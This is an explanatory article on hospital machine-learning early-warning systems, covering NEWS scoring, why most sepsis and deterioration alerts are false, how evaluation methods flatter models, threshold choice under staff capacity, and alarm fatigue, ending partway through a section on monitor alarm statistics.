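# Machine-Learning Early-Warning Systems in Hospitals: False Alarms, Private Validation and Performance Across Hospitals and Wards

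## What is a hospital early-warning system and how does it work?

A hospital early-warning system estimates how likely a patient is to deteriorate and warns staff when the estimated risk is high. The term covers both the score or model that produces the estimate and the rules for whom to warn and what that person should do next. Deterioration means a serious decline, which researchers usually define as death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Some systems look for a single cause of decline, most often sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection.

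For years nurses added up such scores by hand on paper charts. Newer systems run inside the electronic health record, the hospital's database of measurements, test results, prescriptions and notes. Many use machine learning, which means that software derives the risk formula from the records of past patients. The systems look for severe adverse events, such as a cardiac arrest or an admission to intensive care. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems* cites estimates that 5 to 10% of hospital patients suffer such an event.

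### Signs before a collapse

Early warning is possible because the body often shows strain before it fails. A patient who is bleeding or septic may maintain a tolerable blood pressure for a while, but with a faster heart rate and faster breathing. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, note that a fast pulse, low blood pressure, rapid breathing, low oxygen or impaired consciousness can be present for several hours before an arrest, a transfer or a death.

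*The prevalence and significance of abnormal vital signs* (2016) examined 7,851 patients in an American registry whose hearts stopped in hospital. Between one and four hours before the arrest, 59.4% had at least one abnormal reading among heart rate, breathing rate and systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two blood pressure figures), and 13.4% had a severely abnormal one. About four in ten had no abnormal reading in that window. A heart rate of 100 counted as abnormal, although many patients in no danger have one. The registry also includes only patients who went on to arrest, so it cannot show how often patients with the same signs do not arrest.

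Whether anyone notices the signs depends on where the patient is. In intensive care, monitors run continuously and produce thousands of measurements per patient per day (Sadanandan, 2026, *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU*). Emergency department staff see a stream of new patients whose conditions vary widely in severity, and at first they have little more than one set of vital signs for each. On a general ward, a nurse typically checks each patient every four to eight hours, according to *Impact on Patient Outcomes of Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring on Medical Wards*, and looks after more patients than an intensive care nurse does.

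Patients can deteriorate unnoticed between routine checks of their vital signs. *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which surgical patients wore continuous monitors whose readings were hidden from staff. Nurses measuring every four hours missed more than 90% of the episodes in which a patient's oxygen saturation stayed below 90% for a full hour. Many of the deaths also occur on wards. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* cites a European study of surgery in which 73% of the patients who died in hospital had never been in intensive care.

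### Limit alarms, points scores and machine-learning models

The oldest kind of warning is the limit alarm, in which a bedside monitor or worn sensor sounds or sends a signal when one measurement crosses a fixed limit. In their trial on two surgical wards, Khanna and colleagues set the limits at a heart rate above 110, an oxygen saturation below 90% and a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) below 65. Crossing a limit sent an alert to the nurses' phones. If the patient's own nurse did not respond, the alert went to other nurses and then to the unit manager. For the comparison patients, the monitors kept only emergency limits, such as a heart rate above 150 or an oxygen saturation below 80%. Setting alarm limits takes judgement, as the gap between these two sets suggests.

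A points score gives each of several measurements points according to how far it lies from normal, and staff respond according to the total. The best known is the National Early Warning Score, or NEWS, which the Royal College of Physicians, a British professional body for doctors, introduced in 2012 and revised in *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). Clinical Services Journal's *Updated NICE guidance on sepsis* reports that NHS England endorses the revised version. The committee that developed NEWS compared the point values of existing scores and adjusted them by clinical opinion. The advantage over limit alarms is that small changes add up, so a patient can reach 12 points, far into the dangerous range, without any single extreme value.

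Machine-learning models are fitted to data instead of relying on the committee's judgement. For *Machine Learning Models Versus the National Early Warning Score System*, Lashen, St John and colleagues took 951,591 sets of vital signs from past patients at a hospital in Abu Dhabi. They labelled each set by whether the patient died or went to intensive care within a given time, which was 24 hours in the main analysis, and then fitted models to predict the label. The simplest, logistic regression, takes a weighted sum of the measurements and turns it into a number between 0 and 1. Gradient boosting combines many small decision trees, and a neural network passes the measurements through layers of simple calculations. Lashen and colleagues object that points scores have hand-set cut-offs that are hard to adapt to a different population, and that they ignore how the measurements relate to one another.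 They concede that a points score is much easier to interpret. A nurse can check a NEWS total in her head, but nobody can do that with several hundred trees.

Such models can also use far more than vital signs. Sadanandan's intensive care model uses 48 hours of vital signs and laboratory results, along with the latest radiology report, and makes a new prediction every hour. Other models use waveforms, such as the heart's electrical trace. But the events being predicted are rare even in intensive care, where only 2.8% of Sadanandan's hourly samples fell within the 24 hours before a new event.

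### One patient, scored with NEWS

In a hypothetical case, a nurse measures a 71-year-old woman's vital signs at 06:00 and 10:00 on the second day after her bowel surgery.

| Measurement | 06:00 | Points | 10:00 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 18 | 0 | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% | 0 | 94% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 118 | 0 | 108 | 1 |
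| Pulse | 92 | 1 | 104 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 37.6 °C | 0 | 38.4 °C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **1** | | **6** |

The nurse looks up each value in the NEWS chart. A rate of 12 to 20 breaths a minute scores 0 and a rate of 21 to 24 scores 2, so the patient's change from 18 to 22 adds 2 points. An oxygen saturation of 94 or 95%, a systolic pressure of 101 to 110, a pulse of 91 to 110 and a temperature of 38.1 to 39.0 °C each score 1. The patient is fully awake and breathing ordinary air, which adds nothing.

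The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets out the response to each total. At 1 point, the nurse only needs to repeat the measurements within four to six hours. At 5 or more, the nurse must tell the medical team immediately, request an urgent assessment and repeat the measurements at least hourly. At 7 or more, the patient needs continuous monitoring and an emergency visit from a team with critical care skills. Our patient has a fever and recently had an operation, so her score of 6 should also prompt staff to consider sepsis. Yet none of the limits that Khanna and colleagues used would have set off an alarm, because her pulse is under 110, her oxygen saturation is above 90%, and her blood pressure of 108 over 62 gives a mean of about 77.

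Suppose the nurse now gives her oxygen and her saturation rises to 96%. She loses the point for low saturation but gains 2 for needing oxygen, so her total rises to 7. The score is designed this way because a patient who needs help to reach a normal value is sicker than one who does not. If she also became confused, she would gain another 3 points.

Across groups of patients, higher totals go with a higher risk of death. The Royal College of Physicians reproduces audit figures for 2,003 patients with sepsis, scored on arrival in British emergency departments. Of those with 0 to 4 points, 5.5% died within 30 days, compared with 11.3% of those with 5 or 6 points and 27.6% of those with 9 or more. The score can still mislead in particular patients. Some people with chronic lung disease should have an oxygen saturation of only 88 to 92%, and under the original NEWS such a patient on oxygen could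 score 5 points while within that range. The 2017 revision added a separate oxygen scale for these patients.

### From data to response

A correct score helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. Yin and colleagues describe surveillance as a chain in which staff and software acquire data, interpret them, communicate the risk and respond. They argue that the effect on patients may depend more on the whole chain than on the algorithm. A system at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina is an example of this chain. DIHI, Duke's institute for health innovation, switched it on at Duke University Hospital in May 2025 for adults on intermediate and stepdown units, which care for patients who need closer monitoring than an ordinary ward provides.

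The software pulls data from the health record every 20 minutes, but the data may be missing or old. *Reliability of an all-in-one wearable sensor for continuous vital signs monitoring* notes that early warning scores are often incomplete and sometimes absent. Models commonly fill a gap with the last recorded value, as the one in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* does. On a ward where nurses measure vital signs every four hours, a model with a 20-minute cycle could produce a dozen scores in a row from the same pulse and blood pressure.

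The Duke model uses these data to compute the patient's risk of deteriorating within the next 12 hours. The estimate can be wrong because the record lacks something a nurse at the bedside can see, or because the formula suits a different group of patients.

If the risk exceeds a preset threshold, the system sends a page. The threshold is hard to set. The Royal College of Physicians observes that an oversensitive score would have overwhelmed hospitals, while an insensitive one would have missed the chance to treat early. At Duke Regional Hospital, DIHI planned to set the thresholds based partly on how well past notifications matched real events and partly on how much work the nurses there could take on, so what counts as "high risk" depends partly on staffing.

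The page goes to the phone of the charge nurse on a dedicated patient response team. It gives the patient, bed, risk level and time of the prediction, but no reason for it, though DIHI intends to add flags that hint at one. The system then sends nothing more about that patient for six hours, to spare the nurses repeated pages and let new data accumulate. DIHI lengthened this pause from four hours while working with the nursing team. The drawback is that a patient who gets sharply worse in the fifth hour triggers no second page. By mid-April 2026 the system had sent 3,966 pages about 1,437 hospital stays, nearly three per stay. DIHI reports 8.7 pages a day, but the total averages about 12 a day since launch, so the daily number has probably fallen, perhaps because of the longer pause.

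Duke's earlier system gave it reason to be sparing with alerts. *Minimal Impact of Implemented Early Warning Score and Best Practice Alert* describes that system, which computed NEWS inside the health record and showed staff an alert (a message sent when a score crosses its threshold, as distinct from an alarm). It issued 175,357 alerts at two hospitals. Within 12 hours of an alert, the patient was transferred to intensive care or died 2.2% of the time at the academic hospital and 7.4% at the community hospital. Frontline nurses generally ignored the alerts. Across 85,322 patients from before and after the launch, the rate of transfer or death did not clearly change. The adjusted hazard ratio, in which 1 means no difference, was 0.94 at one hospital and 0.90 at the other. Both margins of error included 1, so the figures neither show a modest benefit nor rule one out.

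The last step is the response. At Duke Raleigh Hospital, which joined in January 2026, the nurse who receives a page reviews the chart and briefly examines the patient. If the patient is actively deteriorating, the nurse calls the rapid response team (staff with critical care skills who come to patients outside intensive care) and confers with the senior doctor. If there is only cause for concern, the nurse informs the doctor on call and the bedside nurse. Either way, the patient stays on the nurse's rounds for the next 24 hours. The response can fail if nobody is free to come, or if those who come have no agreed plan. DIHI acknowledges that Duke began with no standard hand-off between teams and no protocol for the first steps of treatment. Some patients die even when the warning is right and the treatment is good.

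### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a model watches 100 patients, and count each patient once. Ten of them deteriorate.

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| **Total** | **10** | **90** | **100** |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the system flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom it does not flag, here 72 of 90, also 80%. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, here 8 of 26, or 31%. The PPV is the figure nurses notice when they answer alerts, and it is much lower than the other two because far more patients stay well than deteriorate.

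All three change when the hospital moves the threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not, which is why researchers like it. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ten patients who deteriorated and the other ninety make 900 possible pairs, and an AUROC of 0.85 means that the patient who deteriorated has the higher score in 765 of them. The AUROC measures only how well the system ranks patients and does not measure how many alerts a nurse will receive.

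The AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match the rate at which patients actually deteriorate. If a well-calibrated model gives 20 patients a risk of 30% each, about six of them should deteriorate. If the model doubled every patient's risk, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but the model would be poorly calibrated and a fixed threshold would flag far more people.

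Lead time is the interval between an alert and the event it predicts. An alert at 02:00 for a patient who moves to intensive care at 09:00 has a lead time of seven hours. Long lead times give staff more time to act but are harder to achieve. In *Prediction of In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest in the Intensive Care Unit*, the AUROC rose steadily as the arrest approached and jumped in the final three hours.

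Duke's experience raises three concerns about these systems. The most obvious is false alarms, since about 98 of every 100 NEWS alerts at its academic hospital were not followed by a transfer or death within 12 hours. The second is private validation. DIHI checked the new model's predictions against events throughout 2024 and reports that it performed strongly, but the test used Duke's confidential records, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. The third is whether a good result at one hospital will hold at another. The same NEWS alert was right more than three times as often at Duke's community hospital as at its academic one, though both belong to the same health system.

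## Why are most alerts false even when the model is accurate?

Most alerts are false because the events they warn of are rare. Patients who stay well often outnumber those who deteriorate by twenty or thirty to one, so a model that wrongly flags only a small share of the patients who stay well can still send far more false alerts than true ones.

### Rare events and the PPV

Suppose a hospital has N stays and a share p of them, the prevalence, involve sepsis. The model correctly flags sensitivity × p × N stays. It also flags (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) × N stays without sepsis. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the PPV, and N cancels out:

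$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-record company Epic Systems, at four American health systems. At one of them, the University of Michigan, sepsis developed in 4.1% of stays. At a threshold that caught 60% of these cases, the specificity was 83%. Out of 1,000 stays, 41 would involve sepsis, and the model would flag about 25 of them. It would also flag 17% of the other 959, or about 163. Only 25 of the 188 flags would be right, a PPV of 13%, even though the model ranks patients fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.82.

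Keeping the sensitivity and specificity fixed and changing only the prevalence gives very different results.

| Prevalence | True flags per 1,000 stays | False flags per 1,000 stays | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 168 | 3% |
| 4.1% | 25 | 163 | 13% |
| 10% | 60 | 153 | 28% |
| 20% | 120 | 136 | 47% |
| 50% | 300 | 85 | 78% |

As the prevalence of sepsis rises from 1% to 10%, the number of false flags barely changes, while the number of true ones grows tenfold. In every row, a flag multiplies a patient's odds of sepsis by the same amount, 0.60/0.17, or about 3.5. At Michigan, this changes the odds from 23 to 1 against sepsis to about 6.5 to 1 against, so a flagged patient is at much higher risk than before but still probably doesn't have sepsis.

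Even a very accurate test can produce mostly false positives when the condition is rare. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, describe an 18-year-old blood donor who tested positive for HIV. The test caught almost every infection and had a specificity of 99.5%, but only about 1 in 5,000 women like her carried the virus, so her chance of having it was about 4%. They put the rate of deterioration on general wards at about 0.02 events per patient-day. At that rate, about two in three alerts would be correct if a score had a sensitivity and specificity of 99%. If its specificity fell to 96%, only one in three would be correct.

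A high PPV may therefore depend more on how common the condition was among the test patients than on the model's accuracy. *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* (2024) reports a PPV of 82% for a model with a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 80%. According to the formula, those three figures are consistent only if about half of the test patients had sepsis. At Michigan's prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 17%.

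### Why repeated scoring makes matters worse

So far each stay has counted once, but the Epic model produces a new score every 15 minutes. The median Michigan patient received 93 scores, and each one could cross the threshold. If each score for a patient without sepsis had an independent 1% chance of crossing it, 61% of such patients would cross it at least once in 93 scores. Successive scores often use the same measurements, so the actual share would be lower, but it would still grow with the length of the stay.

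An event is also much less likely in the next few hours than over a whole hospital stay. If a patient develops sepsis on the fourth day, almost none of the scores from the first three days were followed by sepsis within hours. When Wong and colleagues tested whether sepsis followed a score within four hours, the model's specificity at Michigan was 96%, compared with 83% per stay, but staff would still have had to check 69 alerts to find one that was correct. These figures imply that only about 1 score in 400 was followed by sepsis within four hours.

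### One model at Tufts, judged in two ways

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) measured how much the results of per-stay and per-score evaluation can differ. Per-stay evaluation counts each hospital stay once, usually using the model's highest score before the event. Per-score evaluation counts every score separately, according to whether the event follows within a fixed time.

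The team studied 31,951 stays, including emergency department visits, at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine near Boston between August and October 2024. The second version of the Epic model ran in the background, and staff did not see its scores, so the alerts could not influence treatment. Tufts used the general model without adjusting it to its own patients. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 stays, or 3.3%. The team dated its onset to when a patient had orders for a culture and for antibiotics, along with a rise of at least two points in a short organ-failure score.

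For the per-stay analysis, the researchers took each septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset, and every other patient's highest score from the whole stay. For the per-score analysis, starting two hours after admission, they took the highest score from the past two hours every hour and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They averaged the hourly results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. An alert meant a score of 25 or more out of 100, the threshold Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

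| | Per stay | Per score |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

The model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6% when judged per stay, with a median lead time of two hours. Its individual scores were only modestly better than guessing at predicting who would become septic in the next eight hours.

The Tufts results also show that prevalence alone does not determine the PPV. Sepsis was more common in patients over 69 than in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%), but the per-stay PPV was lower in the older group (13.7% against 22.9%). The model rarely flagged the younger patients, and its specificity among them was 99.2%. Its specificity was only 67.8% in the older group because many patients without sepsis also had high scores.

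### Why per-stay evaluation flatters a model

Much of the gap arises because per-stay evaluation relies on hindsight. Tuttle and colleagues' per-stay analysis looked at only the last eight hours before a septic patient's onset, so it left out any false alerts the model had sent before then. It also counted a patient without sepsis who triggered 20 alerts as one false flag, although nurses would have had to answer all 20.

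Short stays also improve the model's results. Half of the Tufts patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, while the median stay with sepsis lasted 6.8 days. Patients who leave early have little time to trigger a false alert, and many were probably never very ill, so they are easy to rank below a septic patient. The per-score analysis compared patients at the same hour after admission, so later in the stay it compared septic patients with others who were ill enough to remain in hospital.

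The bias can also make a model look worse than it is. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) built a sepsis model on American intensive care records and applied it to 40,132 stays in Berlin. They followed septic patients until onset and the others until discharge or the seventh day. A longer series of scores is likely to have a higher peak by chance alone, so the patients without sepsis tended to look sicker than they were. The researchers then gave each of those patients a mock onset time, borrowed from a septic patient, and ignored everything after it. The per-stay AUROC rose by 0.08, while the per-score AUROC of 0.67 barely changed. A per-stay result is hard to interpret unless the researchers say how long they observed each group.

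Per-score evaluation avoids hindsight, but the analyst must decide how often to sample the scores, how far back to look for a high one and how soon the event has to follow. The last choice has a large effect on the PPV. At Michigan, with the same threshold throughout, the PPV was 2% when sepsis had to follow within four hours, 3% within 12 hours and 13% at any time before discharge. Under the eight-hour limit at Tufts, an alert nine hours before sepsis counted as false, though a doctor might have found it useful.

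The AUROC also depends on how it is averaged. Tuttle and colleagues calculated it separately for each hour after admission, so giving higher scores early in the stay, when most of the sepsis occurred, could not raise the model's AUROC. That may partly explain why their 0.62 is so far below the per-score AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 that Wong and colleagues found with a 12-hour limit. Another likely reason is that all four health systems in Wong's study had tuned the model on their own patients' records. The figure of 24 false alerts for each true one is therefore specific to one health system, one version of the model and one method of counting. But the four systems in Wong's study also had per-score PPVs of only 3 to 5% within 12 hours, so the low PPV is not unique to Tufts.

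Alerts per patient-day are closer to what staff experience. Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, tested a model for the roughly 100-bed children's intensive care unit at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. They first tested it on a sample that included one moment from each uneventful admission. At a threshold that caught 80% of events, it sent 2.4 alerts for each event it found 12 hours ahead. They then replayed every admission hour by hour, with a 12-hour pause after each alert. To warn before 80% of events, the model sent 0.20 alerts per patient-day, or about 10 per 12-hour shift in a 100-bed unit. When each admission was counted once, the model flagged 9.3 admissions for each correct one. But at 0.20 alerts per patient-day, the 60,251 patient-days in the test would produce about 12,000 alerts and catch about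 400 events, or about 30 alerts per event caught.

Counting by admission also made the model's advantage over the unit's older, rule-based tool look much smaller. When Mehta and colleagues set the model to catch the same share of events as the tool, the tool's burden was about 1.6 times the model's per admission, but it produced more than three times as many alerts per patient-day.

### Silencing repeat alerts

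Many hospitals use silencing, which pauses alerts for a period after each one (six hours at Duke). This spares staff many interruptions, which is important because excess alarms can do harm, but it does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

In the Berlin data, pausing alerts reduced their number but barely changed the mix of patients behind them. At a threshold that gave a sensitivity of 80%, Do and colleagues' model produced 0.55 alerts an hour for patients without sepsis and 0.74 an hour for those who went on to develop it. A four-hour pause cut both rates by about three-quarters, to 0.14 and 0.18. Wong and colleagues likewise found that an eight-hour pause greatly reduced the number of alerts but left the PPV low. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) warns developers against presenting such a reduction as an improvement in the model, because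 pausing alerts doesn't change its predictions.

When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing the system at Tufts for eight hours after each alert, the per-score AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. They think this probably happened because patients who eventually develop sepsis often trigger false alerts earlier in their stay. For example, if a patient triggers an alert at 01:00 and becomes septic at 10:00, the alert comes nine hours ahead, too early to count as correct. The pause then blocks further alerts until 09:00, which covers most of the period when a warning would have counted.

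The simulation may underestimate how well the alerts work in practice because it leaves out anything staff do after the first alert, such as the follow-up rounds at Duke. But if staff dismiss the first alert and don't follow up, the pause hides the patient's later decline.

A less rigid pause could reduce that danger. The system in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* treats a run of high scores as one episode and sends one alert for it. It alerts again if the risk climbs well above the level at which the episode began, but it limits how often this can happen.

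Requiring several high scores before the first alert changes which patients staff are alerted about. In the SepsisAI test, this rule raised the specificity from 80% to 97% and lowered the sensitivity from 93% to 88%. If those figures held at Michigan's prevalence, the PPV would rise from about 17% to 54%. However, the system would miss a few more cases and alert staff later for some patients, since it has to wait for the extra scores.

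### Setting the threshold by what staff can do

A hospital can also choose a threshold based on the number of alerts its staff can answer. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) gives the example of a 20-bed intensive care unit where a model scores each patient six times a day, for a total of 120 scores. If 5% of them cross the threshold, staff get six alerts a day, and with a PPV of 20% about five of the six need no action. If the staff will accept at most two alerts a day and want at least one in three to be useful, no more than 1.7% of scores can cross the threshold and the PPV must be at least 33%. The unit should not use a model that can't meet both conditions, whatever its AUROC.

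*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (2025) describes a less formal version, in which developers show clinicians the number of alerts, the PPV and the sensitivity at several thresholds, and the clinicians choose a threshold they can work with.

Flagging only as many patients as staff have time to check is a sensible start, but it isn't always the best rule. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) analyse what happens when alerts compete with other demands on staff time in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*. Adapted to a ward, their simplest example has a nurse with time to check 20 of 100 patients. Each flagged patient has a 60% chance of prompting a check, and each unflagged patient has a 10% chance, perhaps because a colleague asks for one. The patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the model ranks them perfectly. If the nurse has more checks to make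 than time allows, chance decides which patients miss out.

| Share of patients flagged | Checks called for | Checks made | Checked patients who are truly ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 15 | 9.8 |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | 14.0 |
| 30% | 25 | 20 | 14.2 |
| 40% | 30 | 20 | 14.0 |

Flagging 10% of patients leaves a quarter of the nurse's time unused. Flagging 20% fills that time, but flagging 30% does slightly better because the extra high-risk patients replace some of the low-risk ones the nurse would have checked anyway. At 40%, the newly flagged patients are less ill and start to take the place of sicker ones. If the nurse had time for 40 checks, flagging 60% would be best. Chan and colleagues prove that this kind of system should flag at least enough patients to fill the staff's time, and should flag more only while doing so raises the average risk of the patients they check.

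The gain from going beyond full capacity is tiny in this example, and it depends on patients missing out at random. If the nurse always went to the highest-risk patients first, flagging too many would do little harm. Flagging too few is the more harmful error here.

### When the model with the higher AUROC does less good

Limited staff time also affects which model a hospital should choose. Romero-Brufau and colleagues illustrated this in 2015 with two sample scores. The first had an AUROC of 0.93 and caught 85% of events, but it required 16 calls a day for every 100 patients, and only one call in nine was right. The second had an AUROC of 0.88 and caught 70% of events with six calls a day, of which one in three was right. A hospital that could not manage 16 calls a day for every 100 patients would do better with the second score.

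Chan and colleagues found a similar reversal with real records from 85,160 patient encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. The hospital system was considering sending alerts to a physician assistant, who would watch about 200 patients per shift and could check only some of them. The researchers compared the Epic model (AUROC 0.826) with a gradient-boosting model they had trained on the hospitals' own data (AUROC 0.806). They simulated 8,000 shifts, each with 200 randomly drawn patients, and counted how many of the patients about to develop sepsis the assistant would check in time.

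When the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, the model with the lower AUROC found 13% more septic patients on average, and at most 23% more. The AUROC covers every possible threshold, including those that would flag half the hospital. An assistant who can check so few patients needs a threshold that flags only the few percent with the highest scores, and in part of that range the model with the lower AUROC caught more cases.

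The threshold mattered even more than the choice of model. Always flagging the top 20% or 40% of patients found up to 40% fewer septic patients than using the best threshold for the assistant's capacity. These results come from a simulation, and the researchers based the chances of a check (again 10% and 60%) on a clinician's estimates, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the reversal.

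### Measures that include cost and capacity

Chan and colleagues propose replacing the AUROC with a measure they call Operational AUC. It averages a model's performance over only the thresholds a hospital would use, given its staffing and how its staff respond to alerts. For shifts with time for 10 to 30 checks, their own model outperformed Epic's on this measure, 0.39 to 0.34.

*Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2026) also takes account of the cost of errors. The name refers to part of the "volume over the ROC surface". The ROC curve plots a model's sensitivity against its false-positive rate (1 minus the specificity) at every threshold, and the area under the curve is the AUROC. Partial VOROS first excludes the parts of the plot that a hospital could not accept.

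One limit is the lowest acceptable PPV. Rearranging the PPV formula, with α for the lowest acceptable PPV and p for the prevalence, gives

$$\text{sensitivity} \geq \frac{\alpha(1-p)}{(1-\alpha)p} \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

Ratigan and colleagues cite a survey of critical care physicians in South Korea in which the median answer for the lowest acceptable PPV was 28.5%. At Michigan's prevalence of 4.1%, reaching that PPV would require a sensitivity at least 9.3 times the false-positive rate. In the worked example, it was only 3.5 times as high (60% against 17%), so that alert threshold would fall short of the physicians' median minimum. Reaching the minimum at the same sensitivity would require raising the specificity from 83% to about 94%.

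The other limit is the number of alerts staff can answer. If the Michigan staff could answer only 100 per 1,000 stays, a threshold that produced 188 would be unacceptable for this reason too.

The points that pass both tests form a region of the plot. The hospital then states how much worse a missed case is than a false alert, usually as a range. For each value in the range, the method finds the model's acceptable threshold with the least total harm from missed cases and false alerts, then calculates the share of the region where that harm would be greater. Partial VOROS is the average of those shares. The best possible score is 1, and a system that never sends an alert scores 0.

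Ratigan and colleagues applied partial VOROS to published ROC curves for three deterioration scores, based on 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in Connecticut. The original researchers had concluded that NEWS outperformed both its revised version, NEWS2, and the Rothman Index. NEWS ranked first on partial VOROS only if staff could respond to more than about 5% of cases. If they could respond to fewer, NEWS2 ranked first under a strict minimum PPV and the Rothman Index under a looser one.

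There is less evidence that partial VOROS leads to better choices. Ratigan and colleagues used it to choose among more than 140 models that predicted deaths in intensive care, under one loose and one strict set of limits. Its choices had the lowest average cost, or tied for the lowest, in two American datasets. In every case at least one simpler measure did equally well, but no single simpler measure did so in all of them. In one dataset, some of the chosen models broke the limits on new patients. One, for example, had a PPV of 44% when the minimum was 50%. Ratigan and colleagues suggest setting the limits slightly tighter than necessary to allow for this. They also warn against comparing partial VOROS values between hospitals with different prevalences, because the same minimum PPV rules out more of the plot where the event is rarer.

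## What do constant alarms do to staff and patients, and what reduces them?

Most research on how staff cope with constant warnings is about alarms from bedside monitors, not alerts from prediction models. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, warn against treating evidence on one as direct evidence on the other. A monitor alarm may mean that the patient needs help within seconds, or only that a sensor has come loose, whereas a model's alert is about a risk that is often hours away. Nurses can often change one patient's alarm limits at the bedside, sometimes only with a doctor's order, but they usually cannot change a model's threshold.

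Most alarms and alerts need no action. Alarm fatigue means that staff exposed to many such warnings respond more slowly, more weakly or not at all. Nearly everyone who works in intensive care believes it exists, but it is hard to measure.

### How many alarms there are

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm from the five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse looking after two such patients for 12 hours would hear one of their alarms about every four minutes.

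Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. Movement is a common cause. Brushing teeth, for example, can make the heart's electrical trace look like a lethal rhythm. Other false alarms came from patients whose heartbeats produced an unusually shaped or weak signal.

Few of the true alarms called for treatment either. There were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the 168 episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend drug treatment. But all 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients involved died.

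More recent counts are also large. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, with a median of 9,993 over each baby's entire time on the monitor. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, counted 13,473,594 alarms in the intensive care units of the Charité hospital in Berlin between August 2019 and June 2021. Only one unit had complete logs for that period, so the real total was higher.

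### Why published rates differ so widely

The San Francisco study recorded 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about 1,250 alarms including silent text messages. Researchers who count only audible alarms argue that these contribute most to fatigue. Drew and colleagues included the text messages because nurses notice them and have to decide whether to respond.

Alarm settings also affect how many alarms staff hear. The San Francisco hospital had set its monitors to sound for a slow rhythm called accelerated ventricular rhythm, which the manufacturer's default would have shown only as text. That choice produced 4,361 audible alarms in a month. About 95% were false, and guidelines recommend no treatment even for the true ones. A few patients can also account for a large share of a unit's alarms. One person, whose heart gave a weak signal in most of the electrodes' readings, set off 45% of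 the rhythm alarms the researchers checked.

The largest source of confusion is probably the difference between a false alarm and one that needs no action. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed patients at a children's hospital in Philadelphia and judged whether the monitor had measured the patient correctly for each alarm and whether the alarm was actionable. An alarm counted as actionable if staff treated the patient or consulted a colleague at the bedside, or should have done so.

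| | Correct | Actionable |
|---|---|---|
| **Intensive care, all alarms** | 75.6% | 12.9% |
| Heart rate | 95.4% | 1.0% |
| Oxygen saturation | 82.7% | 38.6% |
| **General ward, all alarms** | 38.9% | 1.0% |
| Heart rate | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Oxygen saturation | 24.4% | 1.9% |

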